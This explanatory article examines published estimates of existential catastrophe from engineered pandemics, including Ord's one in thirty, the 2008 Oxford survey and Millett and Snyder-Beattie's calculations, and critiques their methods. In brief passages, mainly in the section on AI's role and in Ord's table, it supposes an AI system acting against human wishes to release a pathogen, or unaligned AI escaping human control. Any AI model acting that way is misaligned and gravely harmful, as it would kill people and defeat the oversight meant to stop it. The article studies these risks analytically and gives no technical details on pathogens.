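# Published probabilities of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, and AI's share of them

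## What a published probability of existential catastrophe measures

An engineered pandemic begins with a pathogen that people, or an AI system, deliberately altered or made. Since 2008, researchers, survey organisers and forecasting websites have published probabilities that such a pandemic will end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. The best known is from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put it at one in thirty over a hundred years. Other figures are far lower. Bridget Williams, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, compared six estimates of the risk from pathogens, some of which also cover natural pathogens. They range from 0.01% to 3.3%. The estimates use five different wordings of the outcome and three different end dates, so they differ partly because forecasters disagree about the risk and partly because they were answering different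 questions.

### Outcomes

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as a collapse of civilisation without recovery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002, writing of outcomes that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*). Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides existential catastrophes into extinction, the permanent collapse of civilisation, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation continues with little or no value in it.

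A global catastrophe kills a large, specified share of humanity, but humanity may survive it. Forecasters often set the threshold at 10% of everyone alive within five years. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, it is unclear whether any event in recorded history would qualify, because the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of the world's people but took decades. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on a question with a lower threshold, an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity in five years, or about 80 million people today.

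Forecasters need a threshold for extinction that they can check, and they have set it at different levels. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remained. A 2021 figure from Metaculus, a forecasting website, refers to a population fall of more than 95%, which could leave almost 400 million survivors. The U.S. Code (2022) defines existential risk narrowly, as the potential for human extinction, and classes lesser setbacks to civilisation as "global catastrophic risk".

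Estimates from the 2022 tournament show how much the choice of outcome matters. Superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions in earlier tournaments, gave a 1.8% probability to a global catastrophe by 2100 (the 10% bar) from natural and engineered pathogens combined, and 0.012% to extinction. They therefore thought the catastrophe was 150 times likelier than extinction. Ord's one in thirty can't be soundly compared with either figure, though it is close to the first and about 275 times the second. His estimate includes permanent collapses that leave millions alive. The extinction question excludes these, and the catastrophe question combines them with disasters from which humanity recovers.

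*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) misreports Ord's one-in-six total for all causes as the probability of "human extinction by 2100" and sets it next to a 5% Metaculus estimate of extinction or near-extinction by that year. Ord's estimate covers any existential catastrophe, not only extinction, through 2120.

The wide definition is also difficult to apply because whether humanity has lost its potential depends partly on what one thinks a good future would contain. Two forecasters could agree on every event of the coming century and still report different probabilities, because one counts a stable world dictatorship as an existential catastrophe and the other does not. Defining the term by the number of people left alive avoids this problem but leaves out much of what Ord was trying to measure. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, discusses whether to define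 the term by lost potential or by lost expected value.

### Degrees of belief

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) distinguishes two notions of probability. A frequentist probability describes how often something happens in repeated trials. A Bayesian probability expresses how strongly someone believes that something will happen, and it is reached by starting from a prior belief and revising it by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. Human extinction has never happened, so there is no frequency to measure, as *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) observes. The published figures for existential catastrophe are therefore degrees of belief, even when they are based partly on past events.

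Nobody can check a probability of existential catastrophe the way one can check a weather forecaster, by collecting all the days on which she gave a 10% chance of rain and seeing whether it rained on about a tenth of them. Because evidence is so thin, the prior belief, which soon loses its influence in most sciences, also keeps much of its influence on the answer. Readers can still examine the reasoning, where the author gives any. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise states that no standard method exists for calculating p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

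Some of the people who publish these numbers have very little confidence in them. Aird (2020), who compiled a public database of such estimates, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on his 10% for the damage from failing to align AI: "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number." Aird warns that the estimators had often seen each other's figures, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. He announced the database under his forum name in *Database of existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020), where he adds that people who estimate existential risk tend to be already worried about it.

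A point estimate, a single number without a range, also hides how unsure its author is. Rowe and Beard cite a study that put the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001% and 7%, with 90% confidence. They complain that readers tend to reduce such a range to its middle or one of its ends, or dismiss it as ignorance. They think an upper bound of 7% is itself a reason to pay attention. They also point out that an estimate can be useless to an insurer, who needs the actual number, but good enough for ranking two dangers when one is clearly more likely.

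### How people arrive at the numbers

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They found that 45% of the sources for these claims, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion without direct reference to data or a model.

The simplest way to estimate the probability is for one person to think about it and name a figure. The reviewers criticize this method for overconfidence, which gets worse when a person's name is attached to the number. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty fairly well, but few estimators report having had such training.

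Surveys pool many opinions to cancel out individual errors, but this works only if respondents answer independently. Survey organisers have often recruited at conferences, from close-knit fields whose members share the same biases. Multiplying the median answers to two questions can also give a different result from multiplying each respondent's answers and then taking the median. Suppose three respondents give 90%, 50% and 20% for the chance that superintelligent AI arrives, and respectively 10%, 2% and 50% for the chance that it then causes extinction. The medians are 50% and 10%, which multiply to 5%. But the respondents' own answers multiply to 9%, 1% and 10%, with a median of 9%.

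Extrapolation uses the record of smaller disasters to estimate the chance of one larger than any seen so far, assuming that their sizes follow some mathematical distribution. The resulting estimates can vary widely. Two sets of researchers applied the same simple model to the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza, and their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. The past can also mislead because travel, cities and medicine have changed, and because no one would be alive to record a catastrophe that had killed everybody (an "anthropic shadow").

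Another approach breaks the catastrophe into steps and multiplies:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Here A might be an attempt to cause a pandemic, B its success, and C a pandemic so bad that humanity never recovers. The second and third factors are conditional probabilities, which assume that the earlier steps have happened. If each factor is 10%, the product is 0.1%. But suppose that groups able to make a serious attempt are also better at the later steps, so that the second and third factors are 30% each. The product is then 0.9%, nine times as high. Fault trees, which are safety-engineering diagrams that join many such steps with "and" and "or", also handle dependence between parts poorly, a weakness that Beard and colleagues criticise. Bayesian networks, a more flexible relative, handle dependence better, but where evidence is sparse their results depend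 heavily on the modeller's starting assumptions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative.

Forecasting platforms collect predictions continuously from anyone who wants to make them. Metaculus users submit probabilities, which the site combines and scores, so it is not quite a prediction market, where people trade on outcomes, as Beard and colleagues describe it. Their main criticism still applies. Nobody can collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction, and Metaculus had to ask its users to answer that question in good faith. A good record on short-term questions also doesn't show much about accuracy on long-term ones, since superforecasters' accuracy fell significantly on questions more than twelve months ahead.

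The reviewers rated these methods on a scale from Very Low to High. "Accessibility" means how easily a small research group can use the method.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual judgement | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
| Survey | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Extrapolation and simple models, including chains of steps | Low | Low | High | Low |
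| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured expert panels | High/Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Beard and colleagues most want the field to make more use of structured panels, in which experts see one another's reasons and then revise their answers. In his reply, *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), the risk analyst Seth Baum stressed that decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from its final number, and argued that more rigorous methods are harder to use. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted this trade-off but thought the field could easily improve both rigour and ease of use.

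### Time windows

A probability of catastrophe needs a period. Some authors give a figure for a century, some for the years to 2100, and some an annual rate. To convert, let *p* be the probability that the event happens in any one year. Humanity gets through one year without it with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* years in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that it happens at least once in *n* years is therefore

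1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An annual probability of 0.1% over 75 years gives 1 − 0.999⁷⁵, or about 7%. Multiplying 0.1% by 75 gives 7.5%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts futures in which the event has already happened. The error grows with the risk. Aird's database contains an annual extinction estimate of 0.35%, which becomes 29.6% over a century, where simple multiplication gives 35%. Conversely, a probability *P* over *n* years corresponds to an annual probability of 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*), so Ord's estimate of one in six for all causes over a century is about 0.18% a year.

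Teams in the 2022 tournament most often cited a historical rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year for a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. Several teams noted that this rate implies roughly a 20% to 24% chance of such an event by 2100.

The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and that the years are independent. A constant risk is a doubtful assumption for a danger that depends on technology. Ten years at 0.75% followed by complete safety give the same 7% as seventy-five years at 0.1%, and a reader who sees only the total cannot tell which the author had in mind. If the risk changes, one instead multiplies the yearly chances of survival, each conditional on humanity having survived until then.

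A forecaster who is unsure of the yearly risk should not treat the years as independent, because each year without a catastrophe should lower her estimate. Suppose she thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 0.2%, for an average of 0.1%. Her probability of catastrophe over 75 years is 7.0%, close to the 7.2% given by the formula that assumes independence. Over a thousand years, it is 43%, compared with 63% from the formula.

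An estimate for a given period also depends on assumptions about what people will do during it. Beard and colleagues interpret most estimates as assuming that people will keep reducing risk about as much as they do now. Participants in the 2022 tournament were asked for all-things-considered forecasts, so they also had to guess at future policy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls for any single extinction probability to be stated with such assumptions, its endpoint and its time horizon, since estimates may otherwise disagree only because they concern different circumstances.

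### The parts AI can play

AI can contribute to an engineered pandemic in three ways, whichever cause a forecaster credits. In an AI-assisted attack, people who intend to cause a pandemic use AI to help them. In an AI-initiated attack, an AI system acting against human wishes uses a pathogen. AI can also contribute without any attacker using it, by speeding up biology in general so that laboratories everywhere can do more at lower cost.

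Faster progress in biology could raise or lower the risk. Most teams in the 2022 tournament expected technology to make pathogens easier to synthesise or alter, which would put dangerous ones within reach of more people. Forecasters also expected better vaccines and disease surveillance to save lives. An AI-initiated attack is harder to fit into questions written with human attackers in mind. The tournament asked about bioweapons held by states and by "non-state actors", which it defined as individuals, groups or organisations without official ties to a government. Williams suggests that some experts may have been thinking of an AI releasing a pathogen itself, which might fit neither category. That would be one explanation for why the experts' overall estimates of deaths from pathogens were higher than the superforecasters', while the two groups' estimates for the specific routes were fairly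 similar.

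## Estimates before 2020: the Oxford survey and Millett and Snyder-Beattie

### The 2008 survey

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, hosted a four-day conference on global catastrophic risks, which it had advertised as a gathering of leading experts. The organisers gave participants an informal questionnaire asking for their best guess at the chance that disasters of several kinds would happen before 2100. Participants gave separate answers for at least a million dead, at least a billion dead, and human extinction. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published the median answers, including these:

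| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

The respondents thought a natural pandemic was twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people, half as likely to kill a billion, and one-fortieth as likely to cause extinction. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for a billion deaths gives a rough estimate of how likely they thought extinction was once a billion people had died. The result is about one in five for an engineered pandemic and one in a hundred for a natural one. For superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, the two medians are equal, so by the same rough calculation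 an AI that killed a billion people would always kill the rest.

The causes overlap, so a respondent could have counted a pathogen released in a war under both wars and engineered pandemics, and an AI-initiated attack under both AI and engineered pandemics. The medians for all eight causes in the survey add up to 17.6%, slightly less than the 19% median for extinction from any cause. Medians of separate questions need not add up to the median of the total, so the lower sum doesn't rule out double-counting.

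Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results cautiously. They had left out blank answers, but some people may have left a question blank because they thought the probability was zero, in which case the true medians would be lower. They also suspected several biases, including unpacking bias (giving a danger more probability once it is split into named parts) and the availability heuristic (judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind). They don't state how many people answered, and a conference on global catastrophe tends to attract people who already worry about it.

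### The Global Challenges Foundation's figures

The Global Challenges Foundation, a Stockholm organisation that works on threats to humanity, published another set of estimates in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong 2015). For most of its twelve risks, the report gives two probabilities over a hundred years. One is for an "infinite impact", meaning the end of all human life, or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering without recovery. This is close to an existential catastrophe, though it leaves out a stable dystopia. The other is for an "infinite threshold", an event large enough to set off a chain that could end in an infinite impact.

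| Danger | Reaches the threshold | Ends in infinite impact |
|---|---|---|
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% |
| AI | 0–10% | 0–10% |

The entry on synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological systems, covers warfare, terrorism and laboratory leaks. Its estimate of 0.01% is two hundred times lower than the Oxford survey's median for an engineered pandemic, even though it covers a wider range of outcomes than extinction. Pamlin and Armstrong based the estimate on existing ones about possible use in war. They add that only a few countries publish figures on laboratory accidents.

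The gap between the two biological entries is odd. On Pamlin and Armstrong's numbers, a global pandemic that crosses the threshold ends in infinite impact one time in 50,000, and a synthetic biology disaster one time in 100. They explain the very low pandemic figure by noting that disease leaves infrastructure and ecosystems intact, so survivors could recover. An engineered pathogen would leave infrastructure intact too, and their chapter on probabilities doesn't explain why it would be 500 times more likely to end in infinite impact.

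For AI they give the same range twice, 0–10%, because they regard the danger as almost all or nothing, much as the Oxford respondents did. The range is so wide that it is hardly an estimate. They say that the only existing figures came from a small group, many of them AI enthusiasts, and that AI is the least understood danger. They call all their numbers placeholders, to be refined later with expert panels and fault trees.

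They also list the risks of any technology that AI would make possible under AI. Read literally, this puts an AI-assisted attack under AI, although bioterrorism already appears under synthetic biology.

### Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three approaches

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, wanted to know whether money spent on preventing extinction by disease does more good than money spent on smaller biological threats. They grant that extinction by disease is unlikely, since a pathogen would have to reach remote populations and get past every countermeasure. But disease has wiped out other species, including a rat species on Christmas Island, and epidemics that arrived with Europeans killed up to 98% of some Native American peoples. Since no extinction-level attack has ever happened, they estimated the probability in three ways.

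Millett and Snyder-Beattie used the Oxford survey's medians, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for a natural one. Their table of results gives the survey estimate as a range from 0.05% to 2%, but only the upper figure concerns engineered pathogens.

**Laboratory research.** The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had assessed research on potentially pandemic pathogens, which are dangerous microbes that could spread uncontrollably among people. It put the chance that an accident in American research of this kind causes a global pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1% a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this because Gryphon judged deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accidents. They then multiplied by four, on the assumption that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States:

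0.002% to 0.1% × 2 × 4 = 0.016% to 0.8% a year

Next they assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in extinction or permanent collapse:

0.016% to 0.8% × 1/10,000 = 0.0000016% to 0.00008% a year

Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their figure of one in 10,000, the chance that such a pandemic would end humanity, "somewhat arbitrary" and deliberately low. At the high end of their range for how often these pandemics occur, that chance would have to be one in 40 to match the survey's 2%. At the low end, the total would be only 1.6% a century even if every such pandemic ended humanity.

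**Past attacks and wars.** Researchers have found that deaths from terrorism and war roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. If *a* is the exponent, the chance that an attack kills more than *x* people is

*x*^(−*a*)

For biological and chemical terrorism *a* is about 0.5, so an attack that kills a thousand people is about three times rarer than one that kills a hundred. For more than five billion deaths the formula gives

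5,000,000,000^(−0.5) ≈ 0.000014

Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year, so this is also the yearly chance of an attack on that scale. They assumed that a tenth of such attacks would lead to extinction, which gives a yearly extinction risk of 0.0000014, or 0.00014%.

For war, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a power-law exponent of 0.41, which implies that about one war in 10,000 kills more than five billion people. They assumed that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons are responsible for a tenth of the wars on that scale, and that a tenth of those end in extinction, which gives a risk of 0.00005% a year.

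Millett and Snyder-Beattie's terrorism estimate doesn't fit their own data. They count 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. If their power law held for all of them, about 13 should have killed more than ten people. Only one killed anybody, the American anthrax letters of 2001, and it killed five. The formula gives a probability of 1 for at least one death, so it describes only fatal attacks, but they multiplied it by the number of all attacks. Counting only the fatal one would divide the estimate by about 40. But a short record of small attacks can't show how often enormous ones would happen.

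### The gap between the estimates

| Basis | Risk per year | Risk per century | Survey's 2% is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, engineered pandemic | 0.02% | 2% | – |
| Laboratory research | 0.0000016% to 0.00008% | 0.00016% to 0.008% | 250 to 12,500 |
| Terrorism | 0.00014% | 0.014% | 140 |
| War | 0.00005% | 0.005% | 400 |

The survey's estimate covered the 92 years to 2100, and extending it to a full century at the same yearly rate would give 2.2%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie entered it as 2%, but the difference is trivial because the survey figure is about 100 to 10,000 times as large as the others in the table.

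Part of the gap arises because the Oxford question covered engineered pandemics of any origin, while each calculation covers one route. The calculated risks can therefore be added, at least roughly. But the highest figures for laboratories, terrorism and war total 0.027% a century, and the survey figure is about 75 times higher.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie offered several figures because they did not trust any of them. The survey asked for exactly the quantity they wanted, but its respondents had no training in judging probabilities and may not have been typical. The calculations start from recorded events but rely on guessed factors to get from those events to extinction. They present all the figures as order-of-magnitude guesses.

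Using several estimates of extinction risk also let Millett and Snyder-Beattie check whether their conclusion depended on which one they chose. They considered a $250 billion programme to bring health systems up to international standards for a century, and assumed it would cut extinction risk by 1%. If future generations are counted, preventing extinction costs about 12 cents per year of life saved using the survey's 2%, and $1,600 using the lowest laboratory estimate. Preventing attacks that kill tens of thousands costs at least $250,000 per year of life saved, so preventing extinction is more cost-effective on every estimate.

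The choice of risk estimate matters more when Millett and Snyder-Beattie discount future benefits by 5% a year. The survey range then gives costs of $1,300 to $52,000, below the $100,000 they treat as a reasonable price in rich countries, while the calculated risks give costs of $190,000 or more. A government that cares mainly about people alive now would therefore find the spending worthwhile under the survey's estimates but not under those calculated from the historical record.

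The undiscounted sums also depend on humanity otherwise lasting another 1.6 million years. The Oxford respondents, who supplied the 2%, put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 19%. If a risk that high recurred every century, humanity would last only about five more centuries on average, and preventing one pandemic would save far fewer future lives. But even a modest chance that the risk later falls would restore much of the value of preventing one.

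### Why AI is missing

The calculations project past rates of laboratory accidents, attacks and wars into the future, so they don't account for technology that would change those rates. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that their models omit what they consider the main source of future risk, which is technology that would let many more people build advanced biological weapons. They cite the astronomer Martin Rees as putting humanity's chance of extinction at about 50%, largely because of such technologies, but they consider arguments of this kind too contentious to base their estimates on.

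Millett and Snyder-Beattie name several advances that could raise or lower the risk, including vaccines, disease surveillance and DNA synthesis, but not AI. The attackers they describe are states and human groups. The Oxford survey had also asked about superintelligent AI, but they used only its answers on pandemics. A respondent who counted an AI-initiated pandemic only as a death toll from AI therefore added nothing to their 2%.

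A forecaster would have to account for AI by changing the inputs. In the terrorism calculation, ten times as many attacks a year would raise the result tenfold. Lowering the exponent from 0.5 to 0.4, which makes very deadly attacks more common relative to small ones, would raise it about ninefold. Together these changes would raise the estimate from 0.014% to about 1.3% a century, close to the survey's figure. Forecasters can't determine from the historical record whether either change is realistic.

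### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in a blog series that well-known estimates of existential risk are too high. One instalment, *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad 2023), criticises Millett and Snyder-Beattie. Thorstad writes that many of their estimates are orders of magnitude below the 1% to 3.3% for biological risks that he finds among leading members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He argues that Millett and Snyder-Beattie give little credible support even for these lower numbers.

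Thorstad points out that Gryphon's report is a thousand pages long, models no outbreak that kills more than 80 million people, and never mentions existential risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a higher estimate of up to a billion deaths from a modified pathogen, but only their guess of one in 10,000 links a laboratory outbreak to the end of humanity. Thorstad also thinks that power-law estimates of existential risk from biology have serious problems, and that extinction by terrorism is astronomically unlikely before one looks at any particular evidence.

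Millett and Snyder-Beattie had already conceded much of this by calling their figures rough and a key factor arbitrary. But Thorstad also uses the low estimates as evidence against much higher ones, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie can answer that they left out the development they expect to matter most. A reader who replied to Thorstad similarly argued that amateur biology could be far more dangerous in 2085 than in 2023, and that nobody could have empirical evidence of that yet. The reply weakens the argument from history, but it is no reason to prefer 2% to 0.01%.

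Millett and Snyder-Beattie also argue that uncertainty about a very small risk tends to raise the overall estimate of it. Suppose a reader is 99% confident in a figure of 0.01% a century and gives a 1% chance that the survey's 2% is right. Her overall probability is 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 2%, or about 0.03%, three times the figure she mostly believes. Thorstad complains that people in this field rarely consider how small a probability can be, and that some are below one in ten billion. Replacing the 0.01% with a probability that small would still leave her at 0.02%, nearly all of it from the 1% chance she gives the survey. To lower her estimate much further, Thorstad would have to persuade her that the survey deserves less than 1%.

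## Toby Ord's one in thirty

Millett and Snyder-Beattie left future technology out of their calculations, although they thought it was the main source of danger. Ord estimated that danger by judgement. Table 6.1 of his book *The Precipice* gives his estimate of the chance that each of eleven dangers will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
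| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
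| All causes | 1 in 6 |

Engineered pandemics make up a fifth of Ord's total risk of one in six, and he thinks they are over 300 times more likely than natural ones to end humanity's prospects. The only larger risk in the table is unaligned AI, meaning AI systems whose goals conflict with humanity's and which escape human control. The row for other risks covers dystopias, nanotechnology, aliens, microbes brought back from other planets and the most radical scientific experiments. The rows add up to 19%, a little more than one in six. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 17.8%, which is closer to Ord's total.

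### How much precision Ord claims

In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said that he had kept the table's subjective estimates apart from the scientific figures elsewhere in the book, and that his arguments don't compel readers to accept his numbers. He gave numbers because calling a risk "serious" could mean one in a million or something far higher. In the book he warned that the estimates show only the right order of magnitude, and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For engineered pandemics, that gives a range of one in 90 to one in ten.

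In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), Aird called this surprisingly precise for such a topic, though he acknowledged that Ord may have meant only that he wouldn't be surprised by an error of that size. Ord's estimate also has more room to be too high than too low, because a better-informed estimate can't be more than thirty times Ord's but could be thousands of times lower.

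Ord's way of forming an estimate makes a large downward revision fairly likely. Talking about AI, he said that he imagines the probability a much better-informed person would give, spreads his belief over a wide range of possible answers, and reports the average. Suppose he did the same for engineered pandemics, and thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the informed answer is 30% and that otherwise it is 0.4%. The average is

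0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 0.4% ≈ 3.4%

which is close to one in thirty. Yet nine times out of ten, learning more would cut the estimate to about an eighth of its size. Ord gave no such breakdown, but he did say that new evidence could change his large, uncertain estimates the most.

Ord's estimates also take into account how people will respond to the dangers. If humanity carried on mostly ignoring them, he would put the total risk at about one in three instead of one in six. He expects people to respond most to AI and engineered pandemics, as near misses make the power of these technologies impossible to ignore. He didn't give a figure for engineered pandemics without that response, but it would be about one in fifteen if the response halved every risk equally.

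### Why long survival is no comfort

Ord's case for a high figure starts from his reason for giving natural dangers a low one. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had carried a 1% chance of extinction in each of them, the chance of surviving them all would have been

0.99²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000000002

or two in a billion. With a risk of one in 2,000 per century, it would have been 37%, so nobody need be surprised that people are still here. Ord concludes that natural extinction risk is probably below one in 2,000 per century. The argument also covers natural dangers that nobody has discovered yet, because it uses only the length of time that humanity has lasted.

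Wiblin raised the problem of the anthropic shadow, which is that survivors would see no past extinction however high the risk had been. Ord answered that the length of the record is still evidence about the risk. If the risk were high, nearly everyone wondering about it would live early in their species' history, and hardly anyone would live 2,000 centuries into it. Koehler objected that people may have needed that long to become clever enough to ask. Ord agreed that this complicates the matter, and said that some theories of how to reason from one's own existence would cause problems for parts of the book.

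The argument works only if the risk has stayed level or fallen, and Ord wasn't sure that it had for pandemics. The world has about a thousand times as many people as it had for most of human history, farmers keep animals in crowded conditions, and travellers carry infections between continents. On the other hand, people now understand disease, have medicines and public health services, and live in many more environments. Ord couldn't tell which changes mattered more. But in a passage that Thorstad quotes, he thought the risk was unlikely to have reached 1% a century, which would be at least twenty times the old ceiling. He settled on one in 10,000 for naturally arising pandemics, most of it from a permanent collapse of civilisation.

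Surviving *n* centuries suggests, very roughly, a risk of no more than 1 in *n* per century. In the interview, Ord applied this reasoning to civilisation, which has lasted about 50 centuries since the first cities, and got an upper limit of 2%. For the two centuries since the Industrial Revolution, he got 50%. Scientists have been able to engineer pathogens for less than one century, so the same reasoning sets no upper limit on their risk.

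Ord acknowledged that this doesn't make the risk high. It leaves a forecaster with whatever she believed before she looked at the record. Koehler asked whether she should then start from a low probability, since humanity hasn't died out yet. Ord thinks she should start from a realistic guess, and that starting from a deliberately sceptical one is more a custom of scientific debate than a part of rational belief. Much of the gap between one in thirty and far lower estimates comes from this choice of starting point, because there is too little evidence to override it.

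Koehler also noticed that Ord's estimates tend to be higher for dangers with less precedent. Ord agreed that the connection was strong, because precedents provide the data that can show a rate is low.

### Pathogens built to kill

Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics far above the risk from natural ones mainly because, as he told Wiblin and colleagues, someone may be trying to wipe out humanity. Evolution favours pathogens that kill their hosts only insofar as killing helps them reproduce and spread. A person designing a weapon may be aiming to kill. Koehler pointed out that a state would usually try hard to spare its own people. Ord accepted this and ranked the possible sources by their intent to cause a catastrophe and their power to do so.

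In gain-of-function research, scientists make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly, often to learn which natural changes to watch for. The pathogen could then escape by accident. Ord argues in the book that pathogens have escaped from laboratories worryingly often, even from those with the strictest containment. But he told his interviewers that not much of the one in thirty comes from this research. An altered strain might be somewhat worse than its wild relatives, but not thousands of times worse, and would still have great difficulty killing everyone.

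States have more destructive aims and far more resources. Ord counts fifteen that had biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century. The largest, the Soviet Union's, employed about 9,000 scientists and continued for years after the country signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Ord knows of no attempt to make a pathogen that would threaten all of humanity, but he thinks the logic of deterrence could lead a state to try. Biological weapons have killed few people so far, but he warns that if the deaths follow a power law, a short record may not include the worst events.

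Ord's remaining source of risk is a small group that wants everyone dead. His example in the book is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 22 people in chemical attacks, although Thorstad denies that the cult sought to destroy humanity. Ord thinks such groups are perhaps the least likely source at the moment because they are the least powerful. Over the whole century, though, he guesses that they contribute more to the one in thirty than states do.

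He expects this because biotechnology is spreading. The Human Genome Project took thirteen years and about $500 million to read one human genome, and fifteen years later a laboratory could do it in an hour or for under $1,000. Students have taken up techniques within a year or two of their first use by leading scientists. As more people acquire a technique, the chance grows that one of them wants to use it for mass killing. Suppose that one person in ten million would kill everyone if she could. The chance that a pool of *N* capable people contains at least one such person is

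1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^*N*

If one person in ten million had the motive, the chance that a group included at least one such person would be 0.01% for a thousand people, about 10% for a million, and nearly 100% for a hundred million. These figures are only an illustration, and Ord does not estimate how rare the motive is.

Wiblin added that the motive may be more common in a wider pool, since amateurs have not gone through the years of selection that professors have. He also said that the world seems to suffer fewer medium-sized disasters than he would expect. Ord accepted that this shows how seldom people want to do terrible things, but he thinks a record from a time when few people had the means is very weak evidence about a time when a hundred times as many do.

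If Ord is right about the spread of biotechnology, the risk grows through the century. He said in 2020 that he didn't really think a catastrophe from AI or an engineered pandemic could happen the following year. Dividing his figure by ten therefore wouldn't give the risk for each decade. Thorstad quotes the one in thirty as a risk by 2100, but Ord's hundred years end in 2120. At a constant yearly rate, the chance by 2100 would be 2.7%, and it would be lower if the yearly risk grew.

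### The steps without numbers

Ord breaks down some of his estimates. For nuclear war, he multiplies a 5% chance of a full-scale war by a 2% chance that it would end humanity's potential, which gives one in 1,000. He gives no such breakdown for engineered pandemics in the interview or in the book's pages on them. His one in thirty could come from, say, a one-in-three chance that somebody releases a pathogen meant to kill everyone and a one-in-ten chance that the release ends humanity's prospects. If the second chance were one in 1,000 instead, the result would be one in 3,000.

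The spread of biotechnology mainly affects whether somebody will try, but Ord himself lists reasons to doubt that an attempt could succeed completely. Like Millett and Snyder-Beattie, he notes that a pathogen would have to reach remote people, such as researchers in Antarctica and the crews of nuclear submarines. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and European civilisation carried on.

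Ord's estimate also includes permanent collapse, which he defines strictly as a world with no civilisation left at all, as before the first farmers. He notes that civilisation has arisen independently more than five times, which suggests that survivors would rebuild it, but he makes no claim about how likely that is because opinions differ so widely. He also doesn't say how much of the one in thirty is extinction and how much is collapse, so it is unclear how far he would disagree with a forecaster who put extinction by engineered pandemic at one in 1,000.

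### What Ord held back

Wiblin asked Ord how much he had had to hold back about the worst possibilities. "Quite a lot," Ord said. His reason, given in the book, is that dangerous information can escape from a laboratory just as a microbe can, and nobody can take it back. Even a ban can give people ideas. A treaty against biological weapons inspired Japan's programme in the Second World War, because Japanese planners reasoned that anything the Western powers wanted to outlaw must work well. Ord said that people sometimes argue that a pandemic could never kill everyone and ask how anyone would get around the obstacles, and he hopes nobody answers them.

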